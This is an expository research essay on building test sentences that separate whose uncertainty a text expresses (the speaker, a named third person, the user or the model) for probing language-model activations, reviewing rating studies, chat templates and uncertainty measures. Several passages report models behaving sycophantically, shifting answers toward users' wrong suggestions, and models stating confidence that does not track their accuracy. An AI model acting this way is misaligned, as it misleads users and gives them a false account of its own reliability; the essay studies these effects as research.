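Percentages can give Maria and the speaker the same level of uncertainty, but low percentages are ambiguous with "sure". "I am 20% sure that it was before 1900" could report a credence of 0.2, which leans against the proposition, or it could mean that the speaker is hardly sure but leans slightly towards it. People seem to avoid the phrase. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, had 154 students choose the more natural of "I am __% sure that" and "I think there is an __% chance that" for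 various events, and then fill in the number. Those who chose "sure" entered 74.7 on average, and those who chose "chance" entered 53.2. For events that the students put at 50% or less, 68% of the choices were "chance". Restating a low level as a high percentage for the opposite proposition, as in "80% sure it was after", solves the problem. The top of the scale needs its own check, because Nguyen and Salim's models treated "100% confident" and "80% confident" so differently.

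A third method is to describe the holder's evidence without using an uncertainty word. "Nine of the ten bridges on the road date from before 1900, and all Maria knows about this one is that it is among the ten" supports a credence of 0.9 that this bridge dates from before 1900. A probe that has learned to spot "unsure" would not detect this uncertainty. In another experiment by Ülkümen and colleagues, 299 students estimated whether an imaginary friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. They read that Tom wears one either "a few times a week" or "almost every day", and that they had either a vague sense or an impression of having seen it. Both kinds of evidence affected the estimates, but Tom's habits accounted for about 20% of the variation and the remembered impression for about 5%. Frequencies are the better choice because they had the larger effect and because the sentence about a vague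 sense contains the uncertainty word "might".

Using evidence to set the degree of uncertainty has two drawbacks in a study of holders. Maria may draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence, so the text establishes only what she should think. A speaker who reports her evidence also has it, so the two should have the same credence unless the speaker knows something Maria doesn't, such as the date on a plaque. If their credences match, we can't use the sentence to tell whose credence a probe reads. Evidence is therefore more useful for a separate set of test sentences than for the main grid.

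### When the holder changes what a word means

"I think it was before 1900" may express a credence of 0.7, or it may be a polite way for someone who is sure to correct someone else. "Maria thinks it was before 1900" doesn't have this polite use, because the speaker isn't softening Maria's claim. But it can imply that she is wrong, since a speaker who agreed with her could have just said it was before 1900. Readers may then lower their estimate of how likely the proposition is, and perhaps also their estimate of Maria's credence.

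The word "sure" also has different implications for the speaker and for someone else. A speaker with no reservations normally says "It was built before 1900", so adding "I am sure" can suggest that the matter is open to question. A report of Maria's certainty has no equally short alternative, so "Maria is sure" suggests this less strongly.

"Knows" is worse than any of these for the top level. "Maria knows that it was before 1900" implies that it was, which commits the speaker as well as Maria, whereas "Maria is certain that it was before 1900" commits only Maria. A pair such as "Maria knows" and "Maria is unsure" therefore changes the degree of uncertainty for both Maria and the speaker, as well as whether the proposition seems true.

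There is less evidence of politeness effects with "certain" than one might expect. Juanchich and colleagues predicted that people contradicting someone would prefer "I am (not) certain" to "It is (not) certain" to soften the disagreement, but 45% did so in the dialogue they tested. The previous speaker's choice mattered more, as 64% answered "I am" with "I am" and 70% answered "It is" with "It is". These results are a reason to use "certain" or "sure" rather than "think" in the main grid, and to keep the sentences out of dialogues, where the previous turn could affect how readers interpret them.

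### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

Students in the experiment with the two blanks were choosing between what Ülkümen and colleagues call confidence wording ("sure", "confident", "certain") and likelihood wording ("chance", "likely", "probability"). They theorize that confidence wording mainly expresses *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something one could in principle find out, and that likelihood wording mainly expresses *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance. For example, it sounds natural to say one is 75% sure that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, but odd to say one is 75% sure that at least one of two coin tosses will land heads.

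The choice of family depends on the holder. In *New York Times* articles from 2008 and 2009, the researchers found 965 statements of either kind. Confidence wording made up 41% of first-person statements and 27% of second- and third-person ones. Among third-person statements, it made up 67% of those about the speaker's friends, partners and close relatives and 24% of those about strangers and acquaintances. The researchers attribute these differences to how knowable the outcome seems to the speaker. Someone who wrote whatever sounded natural for each holder would reproduce the pattern, using "sure" more often for the speaker and "chance" more often for Maria. A probe trained on the resulting dataset could then appear to distinguish the holders when it was only distinguishing the vocabularies. The researchers left out predictions by machines, so the counts do not show which family people use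 when the holder is a language model.

Even at the same number, replacing a phrase from one family with one from the other can change what readers infer about the holder's reasons. In the experiment with Tom's cap, students who filled in "__% sure" and students who filled in "__% chance" gave similar estimates overall, but the remembered impression had more influence on the first group and Tom's habits had more on the second. In another experiment, readers saw Colin, who was "70% sure" that he would win a poker tournament, and Shane, who thought there was "a 70% chance" that he would. They had to decide which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. Across ten such items, readers made the predicted match 7.8 times on average, compared with 5 expected from guessing. This average leaves out 23 of the 128 readers, who sometimes matched both thoughts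 to one speaker, but including them gave the same pattern.

Naming a holder can change the degree of uncertainty. "There is a 70% chance" names no holder, but "Maria thinks there is a 70% chance" adds "thinks", which weakens claims on its own. Juanchich and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing phrases that have two subjects and two markers of uncertainty with phrases that have one of each. They kept "certain" in both versions and changed only "I am" to "It is". Readers gave the two versions the same probabilities, but rated the "It is" predictions as more informative and more reliant on statistics.

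Confidence wording suits every holder here because the bridge's age is a fact about the past that someone could look up. A second grid could use chance wording for every holder, as in "I think there is a 70% chance" and "Maria thinks there is a 70% chance". A single grid can safely mix the two wordings only if each holder gets both equally often at every level of uncertainty.

### A rating study to equate the levels

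No study seems to have measured whether phrases like these convey the same credence for the speaker, a third person and the addressee. A study could measure this by using propositions that can't be checked and asking how probable the holder considers each one, as Belem and colleagues did with named speakers. It could test 20 phrases, four at each of the five levels, with each of the three holders.

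Each participant rates every phrase once, with only one of the holders, because anyone who saw the same phrase with two holders might repeat the earlier number to be consistent. A third of the participants see "I am fairly sure", a third see "Maria is fairly sure" and a third see "you are fairly sure". The assignment rotates from phrase to phrase, so everyone rates all three holders and each participant's rating habits are spread evenly over them.

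The main question for participants is "How probable does Maria think it is that the bridge was built before 1900?", answered from 0 to 100. Two more questions are worth adding. "How sure is Maria, one way or the other?" measures the degree of uncertainty directly and shows whether a rating of 50 on the main question means that Maria is undecided or that the participant couldn't tell. "How probable do *you* think it is?" detects side effects, such as a hint that Maria is wrong.

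Readers have to provide all the ratings, including those for first-person sentences, because people's ratings of their own certainty can differ from other people's ratings of it. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) had 20 people answer questions aloud by choosing words to complete a fixed sentence, which produced recordings with identical words and different levels of certainty. On a scale from 1 (very uncertain) to 5 (very certain), the speakers rated themselves at 2.6 on average and five listeners rated them at 3.5. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.42. The listeners relied on tone of voice, so the gap may be a different size in writing. But using self-ratings for "I" and reader ratings for "Maria" could still create a difference between holders that isn't in the sentences.

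The entropy has to be calculated for each rating before averaging. If half the readers of a sentence answer 10 and half answer 90, the average credence is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. But each reader thinks the holder is fairly sure, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. This may partly explain the result for "very uncertain", whose ratings varied much more than those for "almost certain" (standard deviations of 2.5 and 1.4 on the scale from 0 to 10).

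A phrase should count as equated only if it passes an *equivalence test*. The researcher sets the largest tolerable difference in advance, for example 5 points out of 100, and accepts the phrase only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between two holders lies within that limit. The more common standard, that the difference is not statistically significant, is easier to meet with a small sample, because a study with few participants rarely finds a significant difference.

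Showing equivalence takes many ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 ratings per holder give an interval of about ±4.7 points around the difference between two holders, so even a difference of half a point would fail the equivalence test. With 400 ratings per holder, the interval shrinks to ±2.3 points. For three holders, that takes 1,200 participants, compared with 94 in Belem and colleagues' study.

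Researchers can also put the same questions to the language model under study. Katz ends a prompt just before the model would give a rating, reads off the probability of each number on the scale and takes the most probable one as the answer. He used this method for tasks such as recognising causal claims and figures of speech, but it would also work for rating Maria's credence. The spread of those probabilities shows how unsure the model is of its rating, which is separate from how unsure Maria is. Given "Maria is exactly 50% sure", a model that reads the sentence well should put nearly all the probability on the midpoint, even though Maria's own entropy is 1 bit.

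Dataset builders should use human ratings to set the levels. If a model takes "fairly sure" to mean 80% when the speaker is the holder and 60% when Maria is, but people rate the two the same, the gap shows that the model treats the holders differently. Rewording the sentences until the model's ratings matched would hide this.

### When the levels cannot be equated

Some phrases will fail, and the simplest response is to drop them. If every phrase for "leaning towards" fails, the grid can keep the outer levels and the middle one. These still separate degree from leaning, but they can't show whether a probe's output rises gradually.

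Another option is to match phrases by rating and let the words differ. If "I am fairly sure" and "Maria is quite sure" are both rated 75, they can share a level. But "fairly" then goes with the speaker and "quite" with Maria, so a probe might use the adverb to identify the holder. The alternative is to keep the words the same and replace the level names with the measured ratings. "I am fairly sure" gets 0.78, "Maria is fairly sure" gets 0.71, and the probe learns to predict the number. The ratings for different holders must overlap over most of the scale, because otherwise the number itself identifies the holder.

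Using both the word-matched and the rating-matched grids is better than choosing one, because each controls for a difference that the other allows. If a probe trained on the speaker's sentences works equally well on Maria's in both grids, neither a mismatch in credence nor a difference in adverbs is likely to explain the result. If it works only in the word-matched grid, it has probably learned the phrases. If it works only in the rating-matched grid, the original phrases probably meant different things for the two holders, and the gap in the ratings should predict how far off the probe's output is.

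## How does a sentence show whose uncertainty it is?

When a bridge sentence stands alone, changing its subject is enough to change the holder, as in "I am unsure", "Maria is unsure" and "you are unsure". But in a chat, the user and the model each write "I" for themselves and "you" for the other, so the same pronoun can refer to two different holders. A dataset that labels every "I" sentence "speaker" therefore mixes the user's uncertainty with the model's.

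### The speaker and a named third person

These two holders are the easiest to write. Studies of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with a user's opinion, already contain roughly matched sentences for them. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put a suggestion before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model's answer. Their templates vary who makes the claim and how strongly. "I insist the answer is B" has one counterpart in which a stranger insisted and another in which a professor did. The speaker's own claim also comes in three strengths, from "I think the answer might be B" to "I'm quite sure the answer is B".

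Some of this wording would make a probe's results misleading. The third-person sentence contains a first-person pronoun, in "a stranger sitting next to me". *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has the same problem in "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B". That sentence also differs in tense from its first-person version, "I believe the answer is B", and reports what someone said instead of what they believe.

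Describing the third person, for example as "a professor", also signals how credible that person is. Yao and colleagues tested base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, and every one gave more weight to the professor than to an unreliable source. A probe that separated "I" from "a professor" might therefore be detecting expertise rather than who holds the uncertainty. Using only a first name avoids most of this problem, as long as the name varies from sentence to sentence.

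### The addressee

"You are unsure whether the bridge was built before 1900" is grammatical, but people rarely have a reason to say it. The addressee knows how sure she is and the speaker can only guess, so the sentence sounds like mind-reading or a reproach. It is more natural as a question ("Are you unsure?"), in a conditional ("If you are unsure, look at the plaque") or as an echo ("You said you were unsure"). But if the dataset uses these forms only for the addressee, a probe can identify the addressee from a question mark or the word "if", so every form in the dataset should appear with every holder.

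There is some evidence that the choice between a question and an assertion has a large effect on a model's answers. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) built 440 prompts from 40 debatable yes/no questions by rewriting each as a set of assertions with the same content. Two grader models scored the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Answers to the questions scored near zero, and answers to the assertions scored about 24 percentage points higher. The questions were about the claim itself, not anyone's certainty, and the study did not look at activations. Even so, an effect that large is a good reason not to pair one holder with questions and another with assertions.

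None of the three forms suits every holder perfectly. "Am I unsure whether the bridge was built before 1900?" is at least as odd as the assertion about the addressee. "If Maria is unsure" is natural, but it mentions a degree of uncertainty without attributing it to her. A probe that responds to it as strongly as to "Maria is unsure" may be detecting only the mention.

Reporting what someone said works best, because "I said I was unsure", "Maria said she was unsure" and "you said you were unsure" are all ordinary sentences that attribute a degree of uncertainty to someone. But they add a layer of reporting that the plain sentences don't have, and the holder may have changed her mind since making the statement. Sentences such as "you can never be sure" don't belong in the dataset, because that "you" means people in general.

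### The model as a party to the conversation

A sentence can present the model as the holder of uncertainty in two simple ways. A user's turn can address it ("you are unsure"), or a researcher can write "I am unsure" into an assistant's turn. The researcher can write this however confident the model is, so the sentence is not evidence of the model's internal uncertainty. System messages, which hold a developer's instructions, also address the model as "you", but an "I" in one has no obvious referent.

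Asking the model to write its own turns would be riskier, because a generated "I think" is weak evidence of whose view the sentence gives. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) tested eight models on 104 items. One version asked what experts generally hold, and another asked for the model's personal position. The frequency of phrases such as "I think" could change a lot without a matching change in how much of its own view the model expressed.

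The *chat template*, the formatting that marks who writes each turn, needs to be the same in every cell. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight open models about themselves with and without it. Adding the template raised the share of answers with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 36% to 53%, and lowered the share with claims such as "I feel" from 15% to 1%. If a dataset took its "speaker" sentences from plain text and its "model" sentences from chats, a probe could tell the two holders apart by the model's disclaiming voice, which linear probes in the same study detected fairly well.

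### Two pronouns and two turns

The table shows who is unsure when each pronoun appears in each party's turn:

| | In the user's turn | In the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| "I am unsure." | The user | The model |
| "You are unsure." | The model | The user |

Both holders appear in every row and every column, so neither the pronoun nor the turn alone identifies the holder. The model is the holder when either the pronoun is "you" or the turn is the assistant's, but not both. This relation is the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of person and turn.

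A linear probe can't work out an XOR from separate marks of person and turn. Let p be 1 for "you" and 0 for "I", let t be 1 for the assistant's turn and 0 for the user's, and suppose that the activation contains nothing else about the holder. The probe's output is then

output = b + w₁p + w₂t

For the two sentences about the model, the outputs are b + w₁ and b + w₂, which sum to 2b + w₁ + w₂. For the two about the user, they are b and b + w₁ + w₂, which have the same sum. A working probe would have to give both sentences about the model a higher output than either sentence about the user, which is impossible when the sums are equal. A probe can therefore classify at most three of the four sentences correctly.

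Adding the degree of uncertainty makes this failure harder to see. If each of the four sentences also has a "certain" version, a linear probe trained to detect the model's uncertainty can fire whenever the sentence contains "unsure" and either the pronoun is "you" or the turn is the assistant's. It classifies seven of the eight sentences correctly (87.5%) without representing who holds the uncertainty. Its only error is on "you are unsure" in the assistant's turn, where the model is describing the user.

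Training on half of the grid is worse. If every training sentence comes from a user's turn, "you" always means the model, and a probe that has learned the pronoun will give the wrong holder for every sentence in an assistant's turn. When the pronoun and the holder both fit the training data, ordinary training probably favours the pronoun. The holder is an XOR of pronoun and turn, which may need larger weights to read out, and probe training usually penalises large weights. In a small artificial network, *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that a linear readout could recover both a plain feature and an XOR, but the largest weight was 13.3 for the XOR and 4 for the plain feature.

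A perfect score on all four sentences would show that the activation contains an interaction of person and turn, but not quite that the model keeps track of holders, because, as *Compressed Computation* notes, readable XORs of input features are common in models. One control is to probe for a meaningless XOR, such as the pronoun combined with whether the sentence is about a bridge or a tunnel. If a probe reads that XOR just as well, its success with person and turn is only weak evidence that the model tracks holders.

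Some models act on the difference. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play a number-guessing game in which one message identifies its writer as the setter, the player who chooses the secret number. If the message is in the assistant's turn, the model is the setter and should wait for a guess; if it is in the user's turn, the model should guess. Five of the seven set-ups (six models, one of them in two modes) told the two cases apart well enough to pass a preliminary test under at least one version of the instructions. The game corresponds to the "I" row of the grid, and a message identifying its *reader* as the setter would test the "you" row.

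### When a probe uses the wrong labels

A probe for "user or model" could also fail because the model sorts holders in a different way. A well-known example of such a mismatch is Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed the model for the colour of the piece on each square. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra non-linear layer did much better. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that the model represents the board linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" relative to the player to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls these the more natural labels, since a legal move depends only on which pieces are the player's own.

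Colour is the XOR of "mine or yours" and whose move it is, so the game has the same structure as the grid. The user and the model correspond to black and white, and the writer and reader of the current turn correspond to "mine" and "yours". A researcher whose probe fails on "user or model" should therefore try "writer or reader" before concluding that the activations contain no information about the holder. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports a relative code like this for the people and things that users and assistants describe to each other. In the four sentences, however, the writer is always "I" and the reader is always "you", so a probe could succeed on "writer or reader" by detecting the pronoun. Ruling that out requires sentences in which the pronoun changes but the holder stays the same.

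### Direct speech, indirect speech and names

Reported speech can vary the pronoun and the holder separately. 'Maria says, "I am unsure"' and "Maria says that she is unsure" have the same holder but different pronouns. If a user writes "Maria says that I am unsure", the pronoun is "I", as in the first example, but the holder is the user. The present tense is useful here because "said" would change "is" to "was" only in the indirect version.

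The activations can reflect the right holder only if the model correctly identifies whom the pronoun refers to, and models from 2024 sometimes failed to. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested four of them on sentences such as "Peter says that I am smart", with and without quotation marks. A description before each sentence favoured one reading, for instance by saying that Peter was arrogant. Without quotation marks, the models identified "I" correctly 99% of the time. With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged over 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%, but DeepSeek V3 fell to 17% when the description favoured the wrong reading. All four models did worse on "you", and their answers tended to follow the description.

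The text around a test sentence should not describe Maria. Before training any probes, it also helps to ask the model under study who is unsure in each sentence. The labels apply only to English, since in Turkish "I" can refer to the person being quoted even without quotation marks, as *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (2024) explains.

Another variation replaces the roles of user and assistant with names, as in a script. In a conversation between Maria and Tom, "Maria: I am unsure" and "Tom: You are unsure" both make Maria the holder. The XOR is the same as before, but neither speaker is the model. *SPASM* (2026), a system that generates dialogues between AI agents, stores each line under the speaker's fixed identity and converts it to "self" or "partner" for the agent that reads it. A dataset could store its sentences this way and print each one both as a chat and as a script. If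 probes find the holder in the chats but not in the scripts, the information probably depends on the special roles of user and assistant.

### Three things a "holder probe" might read

A probe that seems to detect who holds the uncertainty may be responding to any of three properties. *Holder identity* is which individual is unsure, such as Maria or Tom. *Conversational role* is whether the holder is the user, the model or someone outside the chat. *Grammatical person* is whether the sentence refers to the holder as "I", as "you" or in the third person.

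In most chats, a user who is unsure writes "I", so role and person go together. One way to separate all three is to begin each chat with a line that gives the user's name as Maria or Tom:

| What changes | Two user's turns to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical person | "I am unsure" and "Maria is unsure", both from a user called Maria | Maria is the holder and the user |
| Conversational role | "Maria is unsure" from a user called Maria, and the same words from a user called Tom | Maria is the holder, in the third person |
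| Holder identity | "I am unsure" from a user called Maria, and the same words from a user called Tom | The holder is the user, in the first person |

People seldom refer to themselves by name, so when Maria writes "Maria is unsure", a model might take the sentence to be about another Maria. Comparing direct with indirect speech is a more natural way to check the effect of grammatical person.

Dubois and colleagues made a similar comparison by changing "I believe" to "the user believes". The models' answers were slightly but reliably more sycophantic with "I", which suggests that grammatical person affects a model even when the holder stays the same, assuming the models understood "the user" to be the person writing to them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, also found that seven models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", and that "I believe"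 changed the activations in the later layers more. But changing "I" to "they" changes both the grammatical person and the holder, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone.

A probe may respond to who wrote a message as well as to who holds the uncertainty. Li and colleagues isolated the writer's role by placing the same texts, which contained no first or second person, in assistant, user and system messages. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version were clearly separate from those for the other two. A study of uncertainty could do the same by putting "Maria is unsure" in a user turn and in an assistant turn. Maria is the holder in both, so a probe for her uncertainty should give the same output.

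Chat templates can complicate this comparison, because some add more than a label to an assistant's message. The template for Qwen3.8-27B inserts an empty reasoning block. When Li and colleagues left that block out, the probability that the model claimed an assistant's message as its own dropped from 0.79 to 0.10. Labels also vary between model families, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records the exact markers for every model it tests. A researcher who finds an effect of role in one model needs to repeat the test with the extra formatting removed, and then in a model that uses different markers.

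## How can the model itself be one of the holders?

A sentence about Maria determines how unsure she is, because she exists only in the text. But the model has its own output probabilities and activations, so if it answers "Paris" every time, writing "I am unsure whether Paris is the capital of France" into its turn doesn't make it unsure.

A dataset therefore has to include the model as a holder twice, once for its stated uncertainty and once for its internal uncertainty. To vary the internal uncertainty, the researcher has to find questions the model is unsure of, or change the information it has, and then measure whether its uncertainty varies as intended. The result holds only for that model, since a question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. No model can know the date of the unnamed bridge, so that example can provide only the "unsure" level.

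Writing the sentence may still change the model's internal uncertainty. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked how models internally represent whether statements are factual. These representations shifted a lot after conversations in which the model appeared to have played a role, and much less after it had written an obviously fictional story. The study was about factuality, not uncertainty, but it is a reason to measure the model's internal uncertainty both before and after the written turn.

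### How to tell whether a model is unsure

The easiest measure to compute is the probability the model gives to its answer. For a yes/no question, the researcher takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and rescales them to add up to 1. If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.2, the model's credence in "yes" is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. That is the level proposed for "Maria is inclined to say before", so the model and Maria can be placed on the same scale. Longer answers are harder to score. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it usually falls as the answer gets longer. Probability is also split between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Lima" and "The capital is Lima".

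Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The researcher asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same, and calculates the entropy over the groups, which is called *semantic entropy*. If seven answers out of ten give 1883 as a bridge's date and three give 1870, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero, even if the date is wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is also zero for a model that always replies "I don't know".

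Correctness probes, which predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right, need an answer key. Their training labels also only approximate uncertainty, because a confident mistake counts as "uncertain". Such labels suit a monitor meant to catch errors better than a dataset meant to isolate uncertainty.

Finally, a researcher can ask the model to rate its confidence, or ask whether its own answer is true and measure the probability it gives to "true", known as P(True). *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared both measures with the answer's probability and a correctness probe on the same conversations. When the user only asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell although its accuracy stayed flat. The probability of its answer often rose, and P(True) barely moved. The probe's output rose on 79 of 80 questions that the model kept getting wrong, but the probe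 result did not replicate on new questions for four of the other five models. Still, a dataset's labels could depend on which measure is used, so it is safer to record at least two and begin with the items on which they agree.

### How to make a model sure or unsure

The usual method is to compare facts that the model knows with facts that it doesn't. A question about the Brooklyn Bridge and one about a village footbridge differ in how famous the bridge is as well as in the model's uncertainty, so a probe could learn to recognise famous names. One possible control uses two models that know different things. If the first model knows the date of bridge A but not bridge B, and the second knows B but not A, the same two questions get opposite labels in the two models. Such pairs of models may be hard to find, since most models learn from similar text.

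Stories avoid the problem because they contain everything the model needs. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) used 450 short items that Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen published in 2025. In one, someone has hidden a stamp in a yellow, white or black case, and the question is whether it is in the yellow one. The item has two versions that differ in a single premise. One version rules out both other cases, so the answer is certainly yes. The other rules out only the black case, so the answer is uncertain.

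But a story only establishes how sure a careful reader should be. The model Qwen3-4B answered too confidently in 14% of the open stories when it could choose between words such as "is" and "might", in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. A dataset that labelled every open story "model unsure" from the story alone would therefore mislabel many of them. The open version also rules out one fewer case, so a probe could succeed just by counting exclusions.

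A third approach changes the model instead of the text. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* takes easy questions that a model gets right and reverses the usual training step on them, which makes the model less sure of the answers. Methods that kept the altered model close to the original tended to raise its uncertainty only slightly. Both versions receive the same text, so the wording can't reveal the label. But the alteration may also change the activations in ways unrelated to uncertainty, so a probe trained on the altered model needs to be tested on the original, as the paper does with hard questions.

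### Crossing the model's uncertainty with the user's

The next grid is a proposal that combines a story with a statement by the user. A leaflet in the system message says that exactly one of a town's three bridges (North, Middle and South) dates from before 1900, and then adds one more sentence. The user, who hasn't seen the leaflet, says how sure he is and asks "Is it South Bridge?" Each cell gives the leaflet's extra sentence and then the user's statement:

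| | User certain | User unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Model has enough information to be sure | "It is neither North Bridge nor Middle Bridge." / "I am certain of the answer myself." | "It is neither North Bridge nor Middle Bridge." / "I am unsure of the answer myself." |
| Model lacks information | "It is neither North Bridge nor a toll bridge." / "I am certain of the answer myself." | "It is neither North Bridge nor a toll bridge." / "I am unsure of the answer myself." |

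The leaflet doesn't say which bridges charge tolls, so the second clause in the bottom row doesn't help answer the question, but it keeps the sentence about as long as the one above it. In half the items, the top row should rule out South Bridge instead of Middle Bridge. Otherwise a model that is certain would always answer "yes", and a probe could detect the upcoming "yes" instead of the model's certainty.

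The pattern over the four cells shows whose uncertainty a probe detects:

| What the probe has found | Neither unsure | Only the user unsure | Only the model unsure | Both unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal uncertainty | silent | silent | fires | fires |
| The user's stated uncertainty | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| Anyone's uncertainty | silent | fires | fires | fires |

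The cell where only the user is unsure is the best test of a monitor meant to detect only the model's uncertainty, because a false alarm there can't come from the model being unsure.

The user in this grid never says which bridge he has in mind. "I am certain it is South Bridge" would be more natural, but it would give the model an answer in the "certain" column and none in the "unsure" column. Tran's results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. He separated what a user does (asks again, agrees or objects) from any answer the message contains. Giving the correct answer turned at least four times as many wrong answers into right ones as asking again or agreeing did. A message without an answer can still do harm, though. A bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled the models' answers without suggesting another.

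The closest existing experiment does include an answer. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, had simulated users suggest answers and sometimes add "I am about 20% sure I am correct" or the same with 80%. They measured how this changed the model's accuracy and how well its answer probabilities and confidence ratings predicted errors. These are the drops in accuracy on factual and reasoning questions when every suggestion was wrong:

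| Model | No confidence stated | "20% sure" | "80% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 points | 15.3 points | 17.8 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 6.8 points | 6.7 points | 8.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.7 points | 17.5 points | 20.3 points |

The suggestion itself caused most of the damage, and the user's confidence changed it by only two or three points. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of false claims. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, they tested 18 models on 3,462 claims, each worded in 19 ways. Claims with "might" were among the least persuasive. Their dataset does not sort the facts by how well each model knows them, so it varies the speaker's uncertainty but not the model's.

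Both studies imply that the two factors can't be completely independent, because a user's statement can change the model's own uncertainty. The remedy is to measure that uncertainty in all four cells, with the user's statement included. Suppose the model's credence in the top row is 0.98 with a certain user and 0.90 with an unsure one. A probe for the model's uncertainty should then show a small difference between those cells, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the probe is tracking the user's uncertainty.

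Sicilia and colleagues also fitted a formula that lets the effect of one factor depend on the other. With P for the probability that the answer is right, Z for a signal such as the logarithm of the answer's probability, and u for a code for the user's behaviour, it is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + γ₁·u + Z(γ₂·u) + β

The term containing both Z and u is an interaction. In forecasts of conversation outcomes, the full formula explained 5.0% of the variation in correctness when users were right as often as they claimed to be, while the version without u explained none. When users' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, the full formula explained 0.2%. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from what the user's confidence reveals about the answer, and the experiment did not test the interaction term on its own. It also did not read any activations, so it can't show whether the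 model represents the two uncertainties separately.

### Is there one uncertainty feature or several?

Work on the model's own uncertainty has so far focused on how many signals there are, with little attention to whose uncertainty they reflect. Ji and colleagues argue that a single feature governs how much uncertainty a model puts into words. They averaged a model's activations over factual questions it answered hesitantly, then subtracted the average over those it answered confidently. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the model's answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

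To reduce confident mistakes, they then added more of the direction where a model's answers varied but its wording was assertive. Such mistakes fell by about 30% on average. Random directions of the same strength also helped, but less. On one set of questions, the rate of such mistakes for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with this direction. This is good evidence that the direction affects how the model words its answers.

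Verbal uncertainty is a weaker guide to how unsure the model is. Llama 3.1 8B's verbal uncertainty had a correlation of 0.59 with its semantic entropy on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA. Some of the drop on PopQA may come from the measure, because repeated refusals combine high verbal uncertainty with low semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, compared with 5% on TriviaQA. The larger Llama 3.1 70B refused 14% on PopQA and had a correlation of 0.59 there. Even where refusals were rare, the correlation was only moderate.

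Ji and colleagues studied only a model's answers to questions, and their definition would need changing for other holders. They define verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability that a listener would give to the proposition. If the proposition is "it was before 1900", then "Maria is sure it was not before 1900" scores as very uncertain, although it expresses a strong leaning. With a corrected score, the bridge grid could show whether the direction responds when only the user is unsure. If it did, a model might hedge a correct answer because the user had sounded hesitant.

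Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for smaller components using *transcoders*. These are trained to replace a model's feed-forward networks and split the computation into many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers picked the 20 features that were most active in open stories and most strongly promoted "might" or "could" as the next word. Multiplying those features by 2.5 corrected the model's answers on 32 of 34 open stories that it had answered too confidently. Suppressing them in stories the model had handled well cut its expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features did not change answers that expressed certainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is this model's default and that a small set of features overrides it.

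The same 20 features carried over only partly to other ways of expressing uncertainty. Tripling them changed 30 of 82 overconfident answers to "I don't know", but lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below the maximum of 5. Numerical ratings may depend on a different signal, or the model may have given "5" such a high probability that no reasonable boost could change the rating. The researchers favour the second explanation, which fits the average probability of 0.95 for "5" in those cases. The experiment covers one small model with its reasoning mode switched off.

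None of the stories separates the holders of uncertainty either. "It is known that the stamp is not in the black case" leaves the narrator, the reader and the model equally unsure where the stamp is. Changing the sentence to "Maria knows only that the stamp is not in the black case", and telling the model separately that the white case is empty, would make Maria unsure and the model sure. If the 20 features were still active, they would be features for an open question in general rather than for the model's own uncertainty.

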